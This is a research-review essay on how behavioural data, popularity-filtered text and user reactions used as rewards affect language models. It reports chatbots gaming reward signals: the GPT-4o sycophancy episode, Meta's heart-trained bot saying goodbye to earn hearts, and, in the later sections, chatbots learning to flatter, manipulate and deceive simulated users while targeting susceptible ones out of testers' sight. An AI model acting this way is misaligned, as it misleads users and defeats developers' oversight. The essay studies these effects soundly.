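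*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the assistants developed from them, using transcripts of psychology experiments that covered 208,021 people and nearly 26 million responses. Base models predicted the responses better in almost every case. The average gap for models trained to follow instructions was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of the Qwen family, while the base models kept improving. Assistants also give more predictable answers than base models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their top guess was right less often, which more predictable answers alone wouldn't cause.

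Whether an assistant predicts people's decisions better than the base model it was made from depends on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their assistants. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with many rounds, such as one in which a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, even of bad goods. In games with a single round, the assistant predicted better about four times as often as the base model did, and on choices between lotteries, about twice as often.

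Shapira and colleagues think that this is because raters reward fair and cooperative answers during later training. That would make a model better at predicting how people think they should act, which works for predicting choices in a one-off textbook problem but not for predicting what a buyer does when he wants revenge on a seller after three bad purchases. Their results fit this explanation well, since the assistants also did better in the first round of the long games and lost their lead as the players built up a history. But the experiment didn't vary what raters rewarded, so the explanation remains an inference.

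*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the share of people who give each answer to a question. It combines 20 datasets of opinions, moral dilemmas, gambles and other tasks. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. The best of 45 models scored 40.8.

Hu and colleagues examined how the benefit of later training varied with how much people disagreed, using 13 pairs of models. When nearly everyone gave the same answer, later training improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided, and disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two answers. On the most divided questions, later training lowered the score. The researchers estimate that it raised scores by 6.5 points on average through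 effects such as better instruction-following, and lowered them by 1.7 points by making the models' answers less varied.

This agrees with the sameness in OmniBehavior, but SimBench can't cleanly separate the effect of later training from the effect of how the researchers asked for predictions. Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the possible answers but had the assistants write out percentages, because each method suited that kind of model best. This difference in method may be one reason why the larger assistants beat their base models overall in SimBench but not in the psychology experiments.

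SimBench also contains some evidence that text is part of the problem. Models did best on surveys of opinions and worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. This is roughly what we would expect from reporting bias, since people often publish their opinions. The moral choices were hypothetical, so they are also closer to statements than to recorded behaviour such as clicks. On a questionnaire about manipulating other people, the five best models mostly did worse than a guess that every answer is equally common, which looks more like an effect of later training. More reasoning didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without it and 39.5 with it, perhaps because people often answer without thinking hard.

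Later training therefore seems to explain much of the sameness and, less certainly, the politeness. Later training can't explain the main result, because the 8B model that favoured question marks was a base model. Its mistake must come from its training text, how the researchers asked, or both.

### Models trained on what people did

If text is a poor record of behaviour, the obvious remedy is to train a language model on behaviour directly. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known attempt, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the transcripts. They corrected the model only on the words that recorded what a participant chose, so it learned to predict the participants' choices and not the experiments'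 instructions.

Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a new participant made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama. It also did better than Llama in experiments outside its training data, including one that replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another on logical reasoning, a subject that was not in the training data at all. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5, which was better than the Llama base model but about half the score of Meta's own assistant version of Llama (16.6). Training on laboratory choices kept the variety in the model's predictions, but general training as an assistant was more useful for a broad range of questions.

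Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, went further with Chiron, a model trained on about 268,000 records of people. Across 29 kinds of task, it predicted individuals' answers correctly 50 per cent of the time, compared with 39 to 42 per cent for leading general models. However, much of the data doesn't record behaviour directly, and includes personality questionnaires, attitude surveys, essays and blog posts. For most of the experiments, the researchers didn't have individual responses, so they invented participants whose answers matched the published averages. Chiron is therefore impressive evidence that a model can learn how people fill in forms, but weaker evidence that it can learn what they do unprompted.

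Shops and platforms have much larger records of real behaviour, and some developers fine-tune language models on them. Jung and An cite ShopCART, a model about the size of Qwen3-8B. It was trained on click logs and predicted shoppers' next actions better than leading models given only a prompt. They also cite UserMirrorer, which was trained on reactions to recommendations but only matched a leading model on news, much as Jung and An's own model did.

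Other projects combine records of behaviour with written text. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) surveys one such model, HumanLLM, which drew on millions of items from Reddit, Amazon, Twitter and Blogger. Posts and blogs are written text even when a project classifies them as behaviour, so they still have reporting bias.

### Predicting a value and adopting it

None of this shows that a model trained on behaviour comes to share the values behind that behaviour. The simplest test would be to give a language model Schwartz's questionnaire before and after fine-tuning it on clicks or choices. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Binz and colleagues did compare Centaur with other models on ten measures of decision-making and found that it had become more like people, but these measure how a model makes decisions rather than which values it puts first.

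*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to this question. It had models decide which of two patients should receive a transplant, based on details such as age, drinking and number of dependants. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Their choices differed from people's, and from one another's, when it came to dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer. People went against the majority in 17 per cent of decisions, while the models did so in at most about 6 per cent. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made the models' choices more like people's and led them to express more indecision, though still not in the way people do.

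Training on choices can therefore change what a model chooses. But the people in this study were making careful moral judgements about imaginary patients, so their choices were stated preferences rather than records of behaviour. The researchers also tested the models on the same kind of question they had trained them on, so the result doesn't show whether anything else about the models changed. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) is designed to look for wider changes, but it trains models on descriptions of values rather than on people's choices, then tests the models' behaviour.

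There is a good reason to expect prediction and adoption to come apart. Chiron's training includes a survey question about whether cheating on taxes is ever justifiable. For a respondent who thinks it never is, the correct prediction is "never", and for one who thinks it always is, the correct prediction is "always". Training improves the model on both, so it can't be teaching the model to hold either view. Centaur similarly reproduces several different ways of learning in one experiment, because different participants learned in different ways. A model that predicts Alice will open the angry post about the library has learned a fact about Alice. (Matters are different if a developer rewards the model for winning clicks instead of predicting them.)

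The distinction is weaker when the data doesn't identify whose behaviour it records. Upworthy's logs contain nothing about individual readers, so a model trained on them learns one answer for everybody. Jung and An fine-tuned one version of the 8B model to predict which of two headlines got the higher click rate, then asked it which headline *it* would click. Before fine-tuning, it picked the readers' favourite in 53.7 per cent of pairs and tended to prefer headlines with question marks. Afterwards, it picked their favourite in 85.8 per cent of pairs and avoided question marks about as strongly as the readers had.

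Training the model on a prediction task changed its answers about its own choice, which is a very narrow value shift. The change may mean only that the model had started to answer every question about two headlines in the same way, whatever the wording. Schwartz's questionnaire would be a better test because it has nothing to do with headlines. The experiment would also need a comparison model trained on the same headlines with the clicks shuffled, since almost any fine-tuning can change a model's answers a little.

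## What happens when popularity selects the text a model reads?

Readers' reactions can change what a model learns even if the model never sees the reactions. If a developer trains a model only on forum posts with many votes, the model learns from text that people wrote deliberately, but which posts it learns from depends on other people's clicks.

Suppose 1,000 people post about the plan to close Alice's library, 900 of them calmly and 100 angrily. If 2 per cent of the calm posts and 10 per cent of the angry ones get enough votes, the developer keeps 18 calm posts and 10 angry ones. The angry share rises from a tenth to more than a third, and a model that imitates the kept posts will probably sound angrier than the town is. On a forum where people vote for patient explanations, the same filter would have the opposite effect.

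### Votes in training data

OpenAI used a filter like this for GPT-2 in 2019. It followed links that people had posted on Reddit and kept the pages whose posts had at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. That left about eight million pages. This threshold was low, so the filter removed spam and pages nobody cared about but did little to favour viral pages over decent ones. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled this collection and other reference texts, then used it to filter a much larger crawl of the web. Reddit users' votes therefore also influenced the selection of pages that had never been posted on Reddit.

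Researchers also used votes as early preference data. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models on votes from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange before training them on comparisons by human raters. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, pairs two replies to the same Reddit post. It counts the later reply as preferred if it scored higher, because it had less time to collect votes. A model trained this way learns to predict the votes, whereas for GPT-2 votes only determined which pages were in the training data.

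Much less is known about current training sets, because the leading developers rarely publish what is in them. Some open datasets still depend on votes. DCLM, from 2024, selects web pages with a classifier trained on examples of good text, including high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* that social and user-generated text made up about 17 per cent of The Pile, a public training set from 2020. They don't offer this as an estimate for commercial models, and it doesn't show how much of such text developers filter by popularity.

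### Popular short posts and ignored long ones

Xing and colleagues also ran the most direct experiment on selecting text by popularity. From a million public Twitter posts, they made two sets of about 1.22 million tokens (words or pieces of words) each. One set contained posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The other contained posts of over 100 tokens with no reactions. They trained four open models, Llama 3 8B and three smaller models from the Qwen family, to predict the next token in one set or a mixture of the two. They then trained every model on the same 5,000 examples of following instructions, so that it would work as an assistant again.

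The researchers call the popular short posts "junk". Separately, they had GPT-4o-mini sort posts by quality, dividing clickbait, exaggeration and showing off from informative or thoughtful posts. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76 per cent of the time.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B when the researchers split the posts by popularity and length. Reasoning is the percentage of school science questions the model got right when working step by step. The other two columns are scores from 0 to 100 on a personality test. The main figures come from a revised version of the paper, and those in brackets from the original, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, which allowed posts in the unpopular set to have up to 500 reactions.

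| Share of popular short posts | Reasoning | Psychopathy | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 (74.9) | 39.7 (33.5) | 21.9 (18.9) |
| 20% | 71.2 (73.4) | 39.3 (30.0) | 21.8 (22.8) |
| 50% | 69.3 (68.2) | 29.4 (57.2) | 24.0 (29.9) |
| 80% | 64.1 (67.2) | 74.1 (55.8) | 28.3 (21.8) |
| 100% | 57.2 (57.2) | 75.7 (75.7) | 47.0 (47.0) |
| No posts, same instruction examples | 77.2 | 2.2 | 33.5 |

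In both versions, reasoning gets steadily worse as the share of popular short posts rises. The personality scores are much more erratic. With an even mixture, the psychopathy score was 57.2 in the original and 29.4 in the revision, although the two versions seem to differ only in which unpopular posts went into the mixture. The paper gives one score per mixture and does not report the spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of any difference is noise.

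Another reason for caution is that the model's psychopathy score did not rise steadily with the share of bad posts in its training data. It was 25.8 after training on good posts alone, 9.3 with 80 per cent bad posts, and 46.1 with bad posts alone.

Llama was also the only model to change this much:

| Psychopathy score | No posts | Unpopular long posts | Popular short posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
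| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

All four models scored higher after training on popular short posts than after training on unpopular long ones, which is some evidence of a general effect. In the Qwen models, though, the difference was small, between 0.8 and 7.8 points. Training on either set lowered Qwen3 4B's score.

### What the ignored posts did

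Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on popular short posts, but about half of that rise also occurred in the model trained only on long posts with no likes. The choice of popular short posts over unpopular long ones therefore accounts for 36 points of the rise, and the other 37.5 points need a different explanation.

Further training on almost any raw text may make a model lose some of what it learned as an assistant. The researchers tested this in part by training Llama on the same amount of ordinary web text, and on Twitter posts picked at random. The table shows how these models did at reasoning, finding information in long documents, and on a set of harmful requests, where a higher risk score means the model complied more.

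| Llama 3 8B trained on | Reasoning | Long documents | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Unpopular long posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Popular short posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Ordinary web text made the model more willing to help with harmful requests than the unpopular posts did, so some of the damage seems to come from further training itself. The paper reports no personality scores for the models trained on web text or random posts, so we can't tell whether web text would also have raised Llama's psychopathy score to 40.

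The training probably did not leave Llama answering the personality test at random. Random answers should have pulled all its scores towards the middle, but its conscientiousness score stayed between 89 and 90 whether it was trained on popular posts, unpopular posts or none.

Some favourable traits rose as well. Extraversion was 26.4 without any posts, 44.3 after the unpopular ones and 54.1 after the popular ones. Openness rose from 52.5 to about 70 after either set. Agreeableness barely changed after the unpopular posts but fell by 11 points after the popular ones. The effects were therefore mixed, and in the quality split Llama even scored higher on agreeableness after the bad posts (82) than after the good ones (70.6).

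### Popularity or length?

The popular posts were all short and the unpopular ones all long, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of popularity from that of length. Because the sets were matched by token count, the popular set has more than 40,000 posts and the unpopular set has at most about 12,000. Training on the popular set therefore gives a model far more examples of stopping after a sentence or two.

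Xing and colleagues tried to separate the properties by making two further pairs of sets, one that differed only in the length criterion and one that differed only in the popularity criterion. These are the changes in Llama's scores from the long or unpopular set to the short or popular one:

| Criterion | Reasoning | Long documents | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
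| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

The paper's abstract describes popularity as a better indicator of the damage than length, which is true for reasoning but not for willingness to help with harmful requests, the measure here that comes closest to values. Length affected that willingness more than four times as much as popularity did. The comparison doesn't include personality, so the experiment doesn't show whether popularity contributed to the rise in psychopathy and narcissism.

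Popularity can't explain much of the rise in the risk score or the damage on long documents, because random posts had much of the same effect and few of them were popular. Fewer than 3 per cent of posts in the collection had more than 500 reactions, while about half had 30 tokens or fewer. The risk score was 15 points higher with random posts than with unpopular long posts, and 21 points higher with popular short posts. Random posts did a similar share of the damage on long documents. However, they lowered reasoning no more than ordinary web text did, while popular short posts lowered it by nearly ten points more.

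The decline in reasoning came mostly from the model answering without any working. When Llama got a science question wrong after training on popular short posts, it had skipped the working about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the model trained on posts that were merely short. Brevity alone evidently doesn't explain the difference, though it isn't obvious why likes and retweets should select for text that teaches a model to skip its working. Perhaps popular posts are more likely than unpopular ones to assert things without explaining them, but the researchers didn't measure this.

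Xing and colleagues found that the popular short posts had about three times the average score for negative sentiment of the unpopular long ones, and about four times the rate of words like "I" and "me". They also scored higher for anger and insults. A model that imitates people complaining about others and talking about themselves might well come to choose more narcissistic answers. The researchers treat this as a possible but untested explanation, which seems right.

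The unpopular set is also an odd baseline. About a fifth of its posts were near-duplicates of others in the set, and long posts that get no reaction presumably include a lot of advertising and automated messages. Some of the contrast may therefore be between people and spam, and a model's resemblance to spam would not show that it had better values.

Popularity is not a proxy for bad writing either. In the conference submission of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, a post's popularity had a correlation of only 0.07 with its judged quality, compared with 0.46 for its length. The split that did the most damage was not based on what the posts were about, although Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026), a news article from one of the universities involved, blames "frivolous online content".

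### How much the personality scores mean

The test, called TRAIT, has advantages over a questionnaire on which a model rates itself. GPT-4 turned standard personality items into detailed situations, and the model being tested picks what to do in each. Xing and colleagues argue that these choices reveal a model's personality better than its self-descriptions do, and cite evidence that the results stay consistent when the prompts change.

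The questionnaire is still multiple-choice, and *STONIC* found that a model's answers can change with the form of the question. A change in what Llama picks from a list may therefore not carry over to what it writes or does. The risk scores help here because they come from responses to actual requests. They rose too, but in the length and popularity comparison, most of that rise was associated with length.

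Personality traits aren't quite values either. Someone can score high on narcissism and still say they rank concern for all people above power. Nobody gave these models Schwartz's questionnaire, so the experiment can't show which of his values went up or down.

It is also unclear whether the change would last through the training that a commercial assistant gets. The researchers gave the damaged Llama ten times as many instruction examples, which helped but left it 17 points short of the undamaged model on reasoning and 17 points worse on harmful requests. They don't report whether its personality scores recovered. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that varied what models read about AI rather than how popular the text was, found that later training removed most of the effect on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. (Predicting such changes from the training text is a subject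 for the section on deliberately written text.)

The revised paper adds "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X" to its title and presents the results as initial evidence, whereas the original described the hypothesis as validated. No other team seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest thing to a larger test is the researchers' own run with Llama 3 70B, whose score on harder science questions fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on popular short posts. They compared it only with the model that had not been trained on any posts, so the drop could include the effect of further training in general.

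### A filter is not a click log

I would put the most weight on the reasoning results, where popularity had an effect of its own and the damage grew as the model read more of the selected text. They show that selecting text by readers' reactions can have effects that judging its quality would not reveal. The evidence about values comes from one model, whose scores on a personality test changed greatly and erratically, and it does not separate the effect of popularity from that of text length.

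The result also shouldn't be applied to GPT-2. A threshold of three karma removes the least popular links, while a threshold of 500 reactions keeps only the top 3 per cent of posts. Reddit users were also voting on links to pages, most of them much longer than a tweet. Xing and colleagues warn that Reddit's threads contain longer arguments and explanations, and that text from other platforms may do less damage or damage of a different kind.

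Even on Twitter, a count of reactions is a poor measure of what people like, because it includes angry replies and depends on how the site ranks posts. A famous account can also get 500 likes for a dull post. To isolate the effect of reactions, researchers would have to compare posts of similar length from accounts with similar followings.

That would still not test training on clicks. Both versions of Llama learned by predicting the next word of authored text, without data on how many people had liked a post. Jung and An trained their headline model on both the winning and losing headlines from Upworthy's tests, and it learned which were which. A model trained only on popular posts gets no information about what people ignored, so it may learn to write like someone who gets 500 likes without learning anything about what makes people like a post.

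## What happens when people's reactions become the reward?

A developer can also train a model by collecting people's reactions to its own answers and rewarding it for answers that get more of them. The model then learns to do whatever earns those reactions, including things people react to but don't approve of.

### From a heart to a reward

Companies rarely explain how they do this, but Meta has done so for its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on those hearts in three steps.

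The researchers collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation and a label for whether the user had given it a heart. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they added examples with hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. They then trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. In the last step, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made replies like the highest-scoring one more likely. No user takes part in that step, so training relies on the reward model's estimates even when the chatbot starts to produce replies unlike any that users have reacted to.

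Besides hearts, the reward included scores for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3) from two other reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
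|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Training on hearts made the replies more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed their length. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. According to the paper's introduction, hearts increased by 28 per cent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16 per cent fall in helpfulness.

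### How a small bias grows

The goodbyes in the last column show how this kind of training goes wrong. In the data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. People often end a pleasant conversation with a heart, so a goodbye tends to appear just before they give one. A reward model trained only to predict hearts can use this pattern to predict them correctly without learning the reason for it.

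When a developer rewards the chatbot for high predictions, the chatbot can get them by ending conversations that nobody wanted to end. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Even a small bias in people's reactions can come to dominate a chatbot's answers. Suppose a tenth of its answers are flattering and the rest are frank, and people give a thumbs-up to 11 per cent of the flattering answers and 10 per cent of the frank ones. The developer trains the chatbot to imitate only the answers that got a thumbs-up, then repeats the process. Each round multiplies the ratio of flattering to frank answers by 11/10.

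| Rounds of training | Flattering answers | Answers that get a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 22% | 10.2% |
| 25 | 55% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 93% | 10.9% |

After 50 rounds, nearly every answer is flattering, but the thumbs-up rate has risen by less than one percentage point, so anyone monitoring only that rate would see a slight improvement.

Developers usually limit this growth by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the standard version, if training runs to completion, the chance of each answer *y* becomes

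$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y) \, \exp\left(\frac{\text{score}(y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that flattering answers score 0.5 more than frank ones. With λ at 0.5, the share of flattering answers rises from 10 to 23 per cent and stops there. With λ at 0.1, it rises to 94 per cent. The bias in the scores is the same in both cases, so knowing that a reward is slightly biased isn't enough to predict how the trained model will behave.

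Some biases also come from what people tend not to reward. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so Meta's reward model gave some appropriate refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to correct this by filtering the training data, but that made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

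### Seven million comparisons of advertisements

Meta also used clicks to train a model for its advertising service's tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The researchers used data from advertisers who had already tried several human-written texts with the same picture and target audience. They paired texts that each had at least 2,000 views and counted the one with the higher click rate as the winner, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

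A reward model trained on these pairs picked the winner in only about 57 per cent of new pairs, where guessing would get 50. The researchers used it to train a small Llama 2 model to write text that scored well. Eventually the text became repetitive or irrelevant even though its scores kept rising, so they chose a version from before that point.

For ten weeks in early 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that Meta had trained to imitate a set of curated ads. Advertisers with the click-trained model got a 6.7 per cent higher click rate, roughly 3.3 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent, or one extra click per 500 views. They also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their texts. Meta's system favours whichever version is doing best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving it more versions to choose from.

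The experiment didn't measure whether people bought anything, whether the ads were accurate, or whether readers were glad they had clicked. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too rare to give a reliable signal. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, which may have kept out some false claims, though an advertiser might not object to a flattering exaggeration. The study is good evidence that even a weak reward model can change what many people do, but it doesn't show whether the model became less honest.

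### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement with users or praise for them. OpenAI withdrew the update and published two explanations.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the company's primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

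The thumbs data could have contributed to the flattery in two ways. Users may have given more thumbs-ups to flattering answers, so that the new reward directly favoured flattery. Or the new reward may have made the old one count for less, as almost any added reward would. Han and colleagues give a similar explanation for some of the Meta chatbot's loss of helpfulness. OpenAI's account, which the company called an early assessment, is compatible with both. Since several things changed at once, we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

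OpenAI's experience shows why the problem is easy to miss. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because trials with users had gone well. Those trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly checking the model against the same kind of reaction it had just trained the model to get.

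### Do people reward flattery?

If people disliked flattery, training on their reactions would reduce it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 Americans, on how people respond to flattery. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to flatter them or not to.

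| Effect of a flattering reply | Imagined disputes | Imagined disputes, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. In two of the experiments, reported in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the quality of its replies 9 per cent higher. Neither a warmer style nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed the effect on their judgement.

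The experiment on real conflicts had no outside verdict on who was in the wrong, so some of the people who felt they were right may have been. Each person also saw only one kind of reply, and nobody trained a model on the ratings. Cheng and colleagues infer that such ratings would encourage flattery if developers used them as a reward. This seems likely, since a small but consistent advantage in ratings would be enough, but it depends on what other rewards the developers use.

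Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied the ratings users gave in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They focused on conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic partner. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential", and had Claude Opus 4.5 look for it in more than 500,000 rated conversations.

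| Risk | Thumbs-up rate when the risk was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Handing over moral judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Handing over personal decisions | Above average | Well below average |

The last column makes sense if people only mark down harms they have noticed. Someone who sends a message that Claude drafted and then regrets it may come back and complain that it "wasn't me". Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has nothing to complain about, as far as they can tell. But the contrast is partly built into the method, because regret was one of the main signs that the researchers used to identify harmful decisions, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. (Asking for feedback only after people know the consequences is a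 possible remedy, which a later section covers.)

The study is also limited because it compares different conversations. A lonely person who got some comfort may be more grateful than a programmer whose code still doesn't work, whatever the quality of the answers. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, which reduces this concern, but they couldn't observe how the same user would have rated a better answer. The severe cases are also rare. The most common kind, severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations.

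The researchers then tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked those that scored highest with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing from a larger number of answers didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. So this reward model didn't much favour or penalise disempowering answers, whereas users' thumbs ratings seem to favour them. The study didn't test a reward model trained only on those ratings, which would have been a useful comparison.

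### Training for a simulated audience

Researchers can't easily train a chatbot to manipulate the public, so the most direct experiments use simulated people. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users and found that the chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better ratings. Even when only a small minority of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to target them and behaved normally with everyone else, so a test on average users could miss the manipulation.

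The GPT-4o episode came a few months later. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) then extended the simulations to competition for customers, voters and readers. The study used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou told each model to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source.

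The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or article, GPT-4o-mini compared two texts as each character and picked one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the text most characters preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments on the texts.

The trained models usually did better with the audience, though not by much. With the second method, Qwen's posts won 57.5 per cent of contests against those of the untrained model, and Llama's sales pitches won 55.9 per cent. Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved at all (50.5 per cent). A different language model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 texts of each kind for various faults:

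| Share of texts with the fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging harmful acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
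| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Results were worse after training in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell by more than a quarter. The simpler training method changed every figure in the same direction.

"Disinformation" here means only that a text contained numbers that weren't in the source. In El and Zou's example, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post gave the figure as 80. This error matters in a news report, but it is much less serious than an invented story.

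El and Zou repeated everything with a second audience, whose members they described to GPT-4o-mini only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models did at least as well on average with this audience, but several of the harms disappeared.

| Average change in the fault | Audience of characters | Audience of demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | +29% | +18% |
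| Populist language in campaign statements | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | +25% | 0% |
| Encouraging harmful acts in posts | +22% | −6% |
| Disinformation in posts | +71% | +9% |

Some of these changes are probably noise. The untrained Llama's instructions didn't mention an audience, yet 7.8 per cent of its posts contained disinformation in the first set of experiments and 5.9 per cent in the second, presumably because El and Zou had it write new posts. Its apparent improvement after training could be largely chance. The increase in Qwen's misleading sales pitches in the first table is about four pitches out of 1,024.

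The increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts is harder to dismiss. Disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49 with the first audience and from 2.7 to 4.8 per cent with the second, though it fell slightly with the second audience when the simpler method was used. The most consistent result is the increase in populist language, which occurred for both models with both methods and both audiences. I would put more weight on that than on the larger percentages.

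El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself. They could have measured this effect by also training a model on randomly chosen winners.

The researchers checked whether real people agreed with the simulated customers. In 925 choices between sales pitches for 49 products, people preferred the trained Llama's text 56.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This supports the use of simulated audiences, at least for advertising, although only 38 people made the choices. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches as misleading, which would be about one of the 49 in this test, so the result doesn't show that people prefer to be misled. Most of the model's advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

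### When reactions do less harm

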